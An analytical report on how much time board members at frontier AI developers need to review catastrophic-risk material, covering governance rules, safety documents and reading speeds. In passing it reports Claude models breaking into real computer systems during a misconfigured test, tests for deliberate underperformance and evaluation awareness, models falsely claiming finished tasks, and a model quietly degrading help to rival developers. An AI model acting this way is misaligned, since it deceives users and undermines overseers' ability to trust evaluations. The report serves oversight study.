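# How much time a company board needs to oversee catastrophic-risk decisions at a frontier AI developer

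## What directors decide about catastrophic risk, and what counts as overseeing it

A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Catastrophic risk is the chance that such a model contributes to mass casualties, to people losing control of AI systems, or to harm on a comparable scale. Staff at these companies test their models for dangerous abilities, build safeguards against misuse, and write up the results in documents that can run to nearly two hundred pages. Some of those documents go to the company's board, where many members have other jobs. How many hours a year a member needs to review them depends on what the board is deciding and how closely the member intends to examine them before agreeing.

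A company's board of directors appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the largest decisions, and supervises how executives run the business. Its members owe legal duties to the company. An outside director is a part-time board member who is not an executive. Boards often delegate a difficult subject to a few directors, and a board safety committee is such a group for safety matters. OpenAI, in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), named four people to its Safety and Security Committee: Zico Kolter, who directs a machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. A year later, Fortune (2025) reported that the committee still had four members and could halt a release it found unsafe. Kolter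 stressed that its remit goes well beyond existential dangers. It also covers chatbots that damage users' mental health, so the committee has to divide its time between catastrophic risk and other safety problems.

Executives and their staff do the underlying work full-time. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's specialists assess the risks and draft a report, colleagues criticise the draft, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, approve it. The board then receives the report and the internal criticism, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that shares some of the board's oversight role. Companies differ on who makes the final decision, but directors at all of them work from other people's account of the evidence and have to decide how much of that evidence to examine themselves.

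### Four kinds of matter

The most visible decision is whether to release a new model. With each major model, a developer publishes a system card, a document that reports the model's capability and safety tests. Directors have to judge whether the release should go ahead or wait, and on what conditions. OpenAI's Astra shows how serious this decision can be. *Path to Astra*, dated September 2026, announced that the model had met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This means that, given suitable tools, Astra can find previously unknown security holes and work out attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems, largely unsupervised. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level, and reaching it meant that the company needed stronger safeguards.

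Safety framework reports are due on a schedule, whether or not the developer is launching a model. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic's framework calls for a risk report every three to six months, in which the company argues how much catastrophic risk its models pose and why it is proceeding. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that such a report covers some of the same threats, tests and safeguards as a system card, but adds an overall assessment of risk and the reasoning behind decisions to continue. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, put the August 2026 edition at 186 pages, almost all of it new material. Directors have to decide whether the report's argument holds and whether the benefits management claims justify the remaining risk.

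Both documents draw on evaluation results. An evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, and the results include scores, expert gradings and a judgement about whether the model has crossed a threshold. Directors want to know whether that judgement is right and how sure anyone can be of it. Often no one can be very sure. The research group Epoch AI looked at the biological-risk evaluations in developers' model cards and found that automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. An outsider could clearly interpret only the results of those question sets, because the developers gave too little information about the other kinds of test to establish what a given performance meant.

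Incident reviews happen after something has gone wrong, so a board can't schedule them in advance. Each gives a timeline, a cause and a list of repairs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is a recent example. It covers three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems after a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment left the models connected to the internet. A director reading such a review asks what failed, whether the same fault exists elsewhere, and whether the repair is enough.

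These four areas overlap. A release decision depends on evaluation results, and an incident can send the board back to a risk report it has already read. Any estimate of directors' hours must avoid counting the same reading twice.

### Three depths of review

Directors can mean very different things when they say they reviewed a release. In a light review, the director hears management's summary. In a questioning review, the director reads enough to challenge that summary. In a full review, the director checks the evidence well enough to reach an independent view.

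A director may have to judge whether a new model's safeguards against biological weapons are good enough. Anthropic's policy separates two dangers. At the level it calls CB-1, a model might significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known type of weapon. At CB-2, it might replace the scarce specialists needed to develop a new one. For CB-1, the company promises classifiers (programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones), controls on who may use the model without them, and continual attempts to break its own defences. For CB-2, it promises protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses. Stricter safeguards are not always better, because they can also block legitimate work. Anthropic concedes that its Fable 5 model passes requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to a different model, Opus 5, and so is not yet usable for professional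 biology research.

The three depths can also be tested against a real failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they had been vetted by outside vendors, not Anthropic. A software flag meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. Anthropic published a risk report during this period, in February 2026, without considering those platforms as a source of risk. It later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its rating of what the risk had been in February from "very low" to "low".

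A director doing a light review of the new model would hear something like the opening of the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. In it, Anthropic judges "with some uncertainty" that the model has reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and adds that Fable 5.1 carries the same biological safeguards as an earlier model. The director can ask whether the policy demands more at this level, whether staff finished the tests, and what the uncertainty is about. Those questions catch errors visible in the summary, such as a model past a threshold without the protections the policy requires. A director with a good memory might also notice a drift in confidence. In June 2026 Anthropic had already called the CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for previous models. Light review cannot catch anything that management has left out or does not know. It would have missed the contractor gap, because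 managers who believed that the classifiers were running would have said so in good faith.

For a questioning review, the director reads the biology chapters of the current risk report, the matching part of the system card, and the previous versions of both. One Anthropic risk report has a separate subsection on "universal jailbreaks", which are ways of phrasing requests that defeat a model's safeguards across many topics, and on how the company remedies them. The director might ask how many the company has found since the last report and how quickly it fixed them. The director might also ask who has permission to use the model without the classifiers, how many experts support the judgement on CB-2, and whether any dissented.

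Comparing the old and new versions also shows that Anthropic narrowed CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, but by August 2026 it covered only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In the June system card, the company had written in one passage that Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly uplift well-resourced attackers and that it does not cross CB-2. Both statements can be true under the new wording, but they would be hard to reconcile under the old one. The change may be defensible, and thezvi thinks it is reasonable to put the new scenario first but worries about looking only at that path. A director who has heard only "below the threshold" would not know that the threshold had changed.

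A director's questions might have exposed the contractor gap, but the chance was probably not large. A director with no technical training could have asked whether every route to the model passed through the classifiers. But nothing in the February report pointed to the platforms, so the director would have had to think of the question unprompted. Staff would then have had to check the answer rather than rely on memory.

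A full review requires material that the public does not see. The published version of Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which argues that the company's protections met its own standard, omits proprietary details, information that could help an attacker, and analyses still under revision. A full reviewer would want all of that, plus the test data and conversations with the people who ran the tests. The clearest examples come from external reviewers, outside organisations that examine a developer's safety evidence and give their own judgement. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the section of the February risk report on models automating research and development, with access to non-public material. Anthropic had argued that catastrophic risk from this source was very low. In the original version of its review, METR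 said that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Unlike a missing fact or a moved threshold, this kind of error can occur even when every statement in a report is accurate, so finding it requires following the whole argument.

Even a full review can miss problems. A director who read every page of the February report would have learned nothing about the contractor platforms, and the classifier logs would not have helped, because the flag had also stopped the logging. To find the gap, a reviewer would have needed to make an independent list of every way to reach a model and send a test request through each one. That is work for an engineer with access to the company's systems, and few outside directors could do it themselves. After finding the gap, Anthropic wrote that it now thinks other unknown problems of the same sort are more likely.

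### What hours can and cannot measure

"Hours needed" means the time one director would spend in a year on catastrophic-risk matters at a stated depth of review, including reading, briefings, questions and decisions. "Hours available" means the part of a director's yearly board time that can go to those matters. It is hard to tell from outside whether a board is "engaged" or "rigorous", but these two estimates can be compared directly. If the reading for a questioning review takes longer than the hours available, the director is not doing that kind of review, however conscientious they are. Having enough hours does not show that a director used them well.

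Directors need more than time, most obviously expertise. A professor of machine learning will learn more from an hour with a table of jailbreak results than a lawyer will, and OpenAI does not describe any of its four original committee members as a biologist. Extra hours help a layperson up to a point, after which the director needs to spend them learning the subject or have staff. The committee belongs to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring from a company under nonprofit control, found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone dedicated to overseeing the company.

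More time also doesn't make a director independent. A director with a stake in a launch could read every page and still be inclined to find the case convincing. Not For Private Gain points out that Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the board of the company it oversees, and that two newly appointed directors run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers. Anthropic sets a stricter test for its external reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships with anyone there.

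OpenAI's committee has the power to stop a release and has used it. Kolter testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, and that on many other occasions its requests for more information had held a model back. Anthropic's board ordinarily receives a risk report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. The board's explicit approval is required when the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway. Counting the hours directors spend reading doesn't distinguish review before a decision from review after it.

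Directors also depend on people inside the company telling them what is wrong. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to its Safety and Security Committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told the committee's members that the handling of the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and disagree openly. This is their side of a dispute with a former employer, but if they are right, directors could learn less about problems than before even if they spent twice as long in briefings.

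## What company rules send to directors, and what directors say they receive

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules on what their directors see. Anthropic's executives send directors long written reports on a schedule, usually after deciding what to do. OpenAI's executives brief a small committee on each major release, and the committee can stop the release. This difference affects when directors need time, as well as how much they need. A director who has to vote must finish the reading first, whereas one who gets the same document only for information can read it later.

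### Anthropic's board

Anthropic's board has seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), listed six directors and a vacancy in October 2026. Dario and Daniela Amodei are executives, and the other four are outside directors. Preferred shareholders elected Yasmin Razavi, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, names Daniela Amodei as chair, so an executive leads the meetings at which outside directors question management.

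The board has a safety and risk committee. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL, lists its members as Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. Two people can meet at short notice more easily than seven, but they must do any close reading the committee requires, and Narasimhan also runs a very large company. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), the filing describes a committee that helps oversee the safety and security of models. That could mean anything from examining each launch to hearing about launches once a quarter.

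The main document directors receive under Anthropic's policy is the risk report. Reports come every three to six months, so directors can expect two to four a year. They receive each report, along with the internal criticism, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have decided what it means for developing and deploying the models.

Anthropic also usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The two executives see any available comments, but the policy does not list them among the papers that go to directors. If there is a formal external review, the reviewer gets the report within a week of the directors receiving it and has 30 days to comment. A director who reads the report promptly therefore does so without the reviewer's opinion. Waiting a month would let the director use the reviewer's criticisms to choose which chapters to read closely, but by then executives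 may have been acting on their decision for weeks. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing the external review before directors do theirs, and may make that a rule.

The policy has no step at which the board votes on an individual release. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant decisions on development and deployment. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks, but the policy does not require it to show directors the analysis first. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board on such questions. Directors may well see more than the rules guarantee.

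News of models that Anthropic uses only internally can take longer to arrive. If the company starts using a powerful model internally between two risk reports, it has to explain in the later report how it made that decision. Each report covers the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report can be published six months later. A decision made the day after the cut-off might therefore not appear in a risk report for about seven months. The company has to publish something sooner about the most worrying models, within 30 days of determining that their risks significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed.

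### When Anthropic's directors do have to decide

The board and the Trust must approve a risk report only when the argument about competitors' risks, which the policy calls "marginal risk analysis", plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. In a report that relies on this argument in a high-risk industry, the company must also compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe its efforts to warn the public and press for regulation. Reports that need a vote are therefore likely to take longer to read than others.

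The policy leaves questions of interpretation, such as whether that argument plays a "major role", to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two executives who approve the report. A director who wants to check the officer's judgement has to work out what the report's conclusion depends on, which takes at least a questioning review. Sharma also asks who makes sure that the company obtains any required approval before it proceeds.

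Every change to the policy needs the board's approval, and the board must consult the Trust. Anthropic adopted five versions in 2026, on February 24, April 2, April 29, May 26 and July 8, or about one a month over that period. For earlier years, Anthropic (2026) lists one version in 2023, one in 2024 and two in 2025.

Some of these five decisions demanded more of the board than others. The February version was a complete rewrite, while Anthropic described the April 2 changes as mostly clarification. The May version introduced the narrower threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, so the board had to approve a change that a director who heard only "below the threshold" would have missed. The company publishes marked-up copies of most new versions, so a director can find the altered words quickly, but understanding their effects takes longer.

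In the July version, for example, Anthropic revised its threshold for AI that automates research. A model can cross this threshold if AI progress runs at twice its earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. People discussing the policy had asked about a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other things slow it down, so that the overall pace of progress stays level. Under the new wording, that does not count as crossing the threshold. Anthropic must also get an outside review if a risk report covers a model past the threshold and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Directors who approved the July wording as a technical fix were therefore also helping to decide when outsiders must check the company's work.

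Directors see some of this material twice. The introduction to Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the changes to both thresholds since the previous report, along with changes to governance and review. A director who had studied those changes before voting should need little time for these pages, so an estimate of hours should not count them in full again.

### Complaints, briefings and the Trust

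Anthropic's board receives a quarterly update on staff reports of possible violations of the company's policy, including reports that investigators did not substantiate. The company must promptly tell the board about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

These updates are valuable because their information comes from employees, although it still passes through the company's investigation. Anthropic shares the unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees, some of whom will know the underlying work far better than any director. A complaint from one of them could help a director find the weak paragraph in a long document. It could also take up a whole weekend that the director couldn't have scheduled in advance.

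In the April 29 version of its policy, Anthropic made it a formal requirement to brief the Long-Term Benefit Trust regularly on model training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses. The policy does not promise the board similar briefings, which is odd if directors are supposed to supervise the company more closely than the Trust does. However, the safety and risk committee may receive such briefings under its own rules. The board and the Trust both receive the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for improving its safeguards.

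Trustees are about as short of time as outside directors. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, listed four trustees and one empty seat in October. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, joined in July. Stubbs is a Harvard professor and a member of JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. Stubbs and Bernanke joined after the February risk report, so either of them would need extra hours to compare the old and new versions, as a questioning review requires.

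### OpenAI's committee

When OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee independent in 2024, it committed company leaders to briefing the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. Members also receive regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models, and on the results of monitoring after release. They are meant to have regular contact with the safety and security teams, which gives them a source besides senior executives. The full board gets periodic briefings. OpenAI did not specify how often the regular reports and contact or the periodic briefings would occur.

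In its early work, the committee spent 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety and security processes, then made recommendations to the full board. Before the release of o1, an earlier OpenAI model, it examined both the test results and the criteria staff had used to judge whether the model was fit to launch. Reviewing the criteria takes longer than checking whether the model met them. OpenAI also gave the committee the job of approving the framework that sets success criteria for launches.

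For an individual release, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then Sam Altman, the chief executive, or a designee decides whether the model is safe enough, as Stokel-Walker explains. The committee can step in, but these arrangements don't require its approval for every launch. A release can therefore go ahead even if members ran out of time to read the papers, and outsiders can't tell whether that happened or the committee studied the release and found no problem.

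In 2024, OpenAI described a power to delay a launch until safety concerns were addressed, which the committee exercised along with the full board. The committee's powers grew in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit foundation. OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that gives the committee explicit authority to require changes to safety procedures, including halting a release. The committee can do this even when a model meets the company's own safety thresholds, so members can object that the thresholds themselves are too loose. To use that power well, members need to know what the company's tests leave out, and management's summary is a poor source for that information.

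Delaware's attorney general also reviewed the restructuring. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, is not on the commercial company's board. This spares Kolter a duty to the business, but it could also have left the committee without information the company's directors have. The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that the California memorandum addresses this by letting Kolter observe the commercial board's meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety. Observing those meetings also takes Kolter's time, even if only part of each concerns catastrophic risk.

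In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee, and made him a non-voting observer on the commercial board. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) from 2017 to 2021, and later worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government. His appointment gives the committee a second member who could follow a technical argument without help. He also remains a senior technical adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the announcement, he will recuse himself in that role from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. The recusal almost certainly covers only his government work, because applying it to the committee would exclude him from nearly everything the committee does.

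In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. Christiano stresses that these estimates are subjective, but they suggest a board member who will want to examine the information behind management's summary and may press colleagues to do the same.

### What the law asks of directors

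California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous channel for employees who work on catastrophic risks and believe the company is creating a specific and substantial danger or breaking the act. The company must share what employees disclose, and its responses, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it does not have to share a complaint with a director accused in it. For Anthropic, this overlaps with the quarterly updates under its own policy. The law also requires the company to publish a safety framework that describes its internal governance, but lets the company decide whether directors approve releases.

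Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to assign oversight of the most serious risks to the board in its supervisory role, for instance through a committee, or to another suitable independent body. Their boards must also see that the people managing those risks have enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. The code sets no number of meetings or hours, so a company could follow it with a committee that meets only twice a year.

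### When the information does not arrive

All these rules depend on someone telling directors what they need to know. OpenAI's earlier board fired Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss him, gave an example on *The TED AI Show* podcast in May 2024. She said nobody told the board in advance that OpenAI was about to release ChatGPT in November 2022, and that directors learned of it on Twitter.

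Altman disputed Toner's recollection of events. Stokel-Walker recounts that an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. That finding explains why the directors acted, but it does not settle what anyone had told them about ChatGPT a year earlier. Learning of launches from social media would give a board an obvious reason to lose trust.

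If Toner is right, an OpenAI director with two hundred free hours that autumn would have spent none of them on the safety of ChatGPT, because there was nothing to read and no meeting to attend. More time doesn't help a director who doesn't know there is a decision to examine. It would not have helped with Anthropic's contractor platforms either, because even the people writing the reports didn't know the missing fact.

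OpenAI's current rules largely fix the failure that Toner described, since leaders now have to brief the committee on major releases. But someone has to decide which releases are major. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT as a research preview, built on a type of model it already had, so an executive could honestly have left it off the list. Anthropic's "major role" test has the same weakness, because directors at both companies depend on other people to recognise that a matter is important enough to bring to them.

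One could reply that approving each decision matters less than being able to dismiss the people who make them. On this view, directors can use reports after the fact to judge whether executives are doing the job properly, and replace those who aren't. Boards supervise most things this way, and it takes far fewer hours than joining in every release decision. Anthropic's Trust can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors, and OpenAI's foundation can appoint and remove all of the commercial company's directors, so the power to dismiss is strong on paper.

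The events of 2023 count against relying on the power to fire the chief executive. Altman was back within four days, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. A board that can respond to a bad report only by firing the chief executive may be unable to respond at all. Delay is a smaller measure, and directors have a better chance of enforcing it. Kolter's court testimony about the committee's delays is the best public evidence that a part-time body can impose them. Outsiders normally learn little about such decisions. In 2025 Kolter had declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

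Sharma argues that boards should know what a delay would cost before they have to decide on one. Before each launch, the chief financial officer would model a 90-day delay, covering computing bills, promises to customers and staff pay. Any executive who overrode a pause would have to record the reasons before the release went ahead. A director who first learns the cost of a delay on the day of the vote is in a weak position to ask for one, so these ideas are sensible, but they would also give directors more to read.

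### How many matters reach directors in a year

Anthropic's rules imply roughly eleven to thirteen items for the board in 2026: two to four risk reports, four updates on complaints and five versions of the policy. Only the policy versions needed a vote, unless a risk report relied heavily on the comparison with competitors. The count excludes briefings, urgent notices and whatever the safety and risk committee sees. OpenAI's rules do not allow a similar count, because most of its committee's work follows the release schedule and the company has not said how often its "regular" reports arrive.

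| Developer | Matter | How often | Decision or information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk report, ordinary case | Two to four a year | Information for the board and Trust, after executives approve it |
| Anthropic | Risk report that relies heavily on competitors' risks | When the case arises, in place of an ordinary report | Decision by both the board and the Trust |
| Anthropic | Change to the safety policy | Five in 2026, up to July | Decision by the board, which consults the Trust |
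| Anthropic | Update on staff complaints about breaches of the policy | Four a year | Information for the board |
| Anthropic | Substantiated breach with a material safety risk | As it happens | Information for the board |
| Anthropic | Frontier Safety Roadmap | No fixed interval | Information for the board and Trust |
| Anthropic | Briefing on training, tests and safeguards | "Regularly" | Information for the Trust |
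| Anthropic | Individual model release | Each release | No board vote under the policy |
| OpenAI | Major model release | Each major release | Information for the committee, which can delay or halt the release |
| OpenAI | Framework setting the criteria for launches | When the company adopts one | Decision by the committee |
| OpenAI | Reports on technical assessments and monitoring after release | "Regular" | Information for the committee and board |
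| OpenAI | General safety and security briefing | "Periodic" | Information for the full board |
| Large developers under SB 53 | Employees' disclosures and the company's responses | At least four a year | Information for directors |

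## How long the safety documents are, and how long they take to read

A director who read every system card and risk report that Anthropic published in 2026 would spend roughly 64 hours at an ordinary reading speed, or nearly 130 hours at a pace suited to technical material. Reading only the risk reports and the system card chapters most relevant to catastrophic risk would take about 20 hours, or 41 at the slower pace. These estimates are based on page counts, some of them assumed, an estimated number of words per page, and laboratory research on how fast adults read. They cover only Anthropic, but the same method works for any developer's documents.

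### A year of documents

Between February and November 2026, Anthropic made at least eleven releases, counting paired models such as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as one release. Smaller models would add to that count. For example, Anthropic promised Haiku 5.5 for the autumn in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Document | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 system card | 212 |
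| February 11 | Sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 | 53 |
| February | Risk report | 186 (assumed) |
| April 7 | Mythos Preview system card | 235 (assumed) |
| April 7 | Alignment risk update on Mythos Preview | 53 (assumed) |
| April 16 | Opus 4.7 system card | 232 |
| May 28 | Opus 4.8 system card | 246 |
| June 9 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card | 317 |
| June 30 | Sonnet 5 system card | 235 (assumed) |
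| July 24 | Opus 5 system card | 193 |
| August 14 | Risk report | 186 |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 system card | 210 |
| September 22 | Opus 5.5 system card | 235 (assumed) |
| September 28 | Sonnet 5.5 system card | 235 (assumed) |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 system card | 235 (assumed) |

The longest of these safety documents is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who publishes as thezvi, put it at 319 pages in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and the last numbered page of the corrected copy is 317. The page counts for two earlier cards come from short online write-ups. *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) gives 212 pages for Opus 4.6, and allthings.how's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* gives 232 for Opus 4.7.

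The six cards with a firm page count average 235 pages, and the table uses that average for the other five. It is probably too high for the Sonnet models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 says that model does not advance the company's capability frontier, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 says the company sometimes omits its most laborious tests for such models. For the February risk report, the table uses the length of the August one.

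A release can also bring a second document, so a director who sets aside time to read only one will sometimes need more. SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026) described a 53-page report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the people using it. Two months later, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the same day as its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview.

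Publication dates matter as much as total length, because a director with a full-time job elsewhere could keep up with the yearly average and still fall behind in a busy month like June. Anthropic published the Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 cards, totaling 563 pages, twelve days apart. Between July 24 and September 1, it published two more cards and a risk report, totaling another 589 pages. Another two cards followed before the end of September.

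### How much concerns catastrophic risk

Much of a system card has little to do with catastrophic risk. The Fable 5 card has 56 pages on how well the model performs at coding, mathematics, office work and other tasks, and 34 on model welfare, the question of whether the model has interests that deserve protection. Other chapters cover child safety, political bias and conversations about suicide. The time a safety committee spends on these subjects is separate from its work on catastrophic risk.

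Three chapters deal with catastrophic risk. The first reports the tests that Anthropic's safety framework requires for chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misaligned behaviour. The second covers cyberattacks. Anthropic does not treat these as one of its core catastrophic threats, which thezvi finds odd, but a director at a company whose model can break into well-defended systems would be unwise to skip this chapter. The third, on alignment, covers whether the model does what people intend and whether it would hide a failure to do so.

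| System card | Total pages | Framework tests | Cyber | Alignment | Share of first two | Share of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 246 | 36 | 6 | 73 | 17% | 47% |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 317 | 42 | 12 | 119 | 17% | 55% |
| Opus 5 | 193 | 23 | 16 | 41 | 20% | 41% |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 210 | 31 | 14 | 49 | 21% | 45% |

The alignment chapter makes the biggest difference to the reading load, and a director could reasonably skip most of it. Many of its pages concern ordinary faults, such as overconfidence or falsely claiming to have finished a task. But it also contains the evidence on how far the dangerous-capability tests can be trusted. In the Fable 5 card, this evidence is on pages 181 to 216, which include tests of whether the model recognises that it is being evaluated and whether it underperforms on purpose when a test asks about dangerous abilities. A director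 who reads that a model fell short of a threshold, but skips the pages on deliberate underperformance, has to assume that the model did not hold back. For a questioning review, reading only those 36 pages of the chapter may be a good compromise.

Some relevant findings are outside the three chapters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a test of the ability to run covert influence campaigns. A version of the model without its usual safety training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and measured success against simulated people. The details are in the chapter on agents, between sections on malicious coding and hidden instructions in web pages.

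Nearly all of the risk report, by contrast, concerns catastrophic risk. It also covers models that never get a system card. The August edition discusses a system it calls Model 2, which Anthropic intends only for internal use and which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for the company's own researchers, thezvi notes, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A director who read every system card but not the risk report would not have read about Model 2.

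### What repeats from one card to the next

Consecutive cards share some text and much of their structure. The four in the table describe Anthropic's training data and contract workers in almost the same words. All four devote several pages to the same two biological design tests, one on RNA sequences and one on the protein shells of viruses. Someone who has read an earlier card can skip the explanation of each test, but the results are new.

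The cards also carry over conclusions from earlier documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 keeps the "low" rating for misalignment risk from the August risk report, and reports the same expanded biological safeguards as for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic writes its cards partly as amendments that explain how a new model changes the most recent overall assessment. This makes the cards shorter, but a reader who doesn't remember the risk report must go back to it, so a card's page count understates how much there is to read.

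Mowshowitz is probably the closest public equivalent to a director who reads everything, and he no longer gives every part equal attention. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, he wrote that the updates were incremental and arriving faster, so he would concentrate on the differences. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found nothing meaningfully new in the section on training and covered it in one sentence. He can do this because he has read the earlier cards closely, so a new director could not take the same shortcut.

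Sections that look familiar can also contain important news. The introduction to the Fable 5 card mostly repeats earlier ones, as Mowshowitz observed, except for a section on new safeguards that begins on page 13. In the card's original version, Anthropic disclosed there that the model would give less effective help to people developing rival frontier models, without telling them. Users were furious, and within 48 hours the company had promised to make the restriction visible. A director who skipped the introduction as routine would have missed the decision that caused the most trouble that week.

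Summaries can also be wrong. For sixteen days, anyone who read only the executive summary of the same card got the wrong rating for alignment risk. The summary described the risk as "low", while the chapter itself rated it "very low". The mistake overstated the risk, and Anthropic corrected it on June 25.

### How fast people read

The standard figure for reading speed comes from Marc Brysbaert's *How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?* (2019), which combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. The paper estimates that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most reading between 175 and 300. Boards include many older adults and people reading in a second language, who read more slowly.

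People probably read system cards more slowly than these rates suggest, because difficult text slows down even capable readers. In *The Psychology of Reading* (1989), Keith Rayner and Alexander Pollatsek reported that ten college-age readers averaged about 321 words a minute on newspaper articles but about 233 on biology textbooks, which is 27% slower. When reading the biology text, their eyes rested longer on words and jumped back to earlier ones more often. Ten readers is a small sample, but the direction of the result is unsurprising.

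Reading speed also depends on the reader's purpose. *Reading Rate* (1990), by the educational psychologist Ronald Carver, reports that college students typically read at about 300 words a minute when following a text, about 200 when trying to learn from it, and about 138 when trying to memorise it. A director who has to question management about a chapter next week is closer to learning from it than to following it.

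Reducing Brysbaert's average for both hard text and careful reading gives about 115 words a minute (238 × 233/321 × 200/300). This is rough, because it assumes the two effects are independent and because Brysbaert's non-fiction average already includes some difficult material. Still, it makes half the ordinary speed, or 119 words a minute, a sensible working figure for a questioning review. That pace allows some time to study a table or reread a paragraph, but not to take notes or draft questions.

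People who know these documents find them slow to read. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the cybersecurity side of the report, recommends the full report to anyone with "a high tolerance for formal risk-decomposition prose". thezvi called it rough to get through. One reason is that the report's argument about misalignment runs through eight linked claims over about forty pages. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and Anthropic accepts that many of the later claims would fail if it were wrong. A director checking a later claim therefore has to remember the first or turn back to it.

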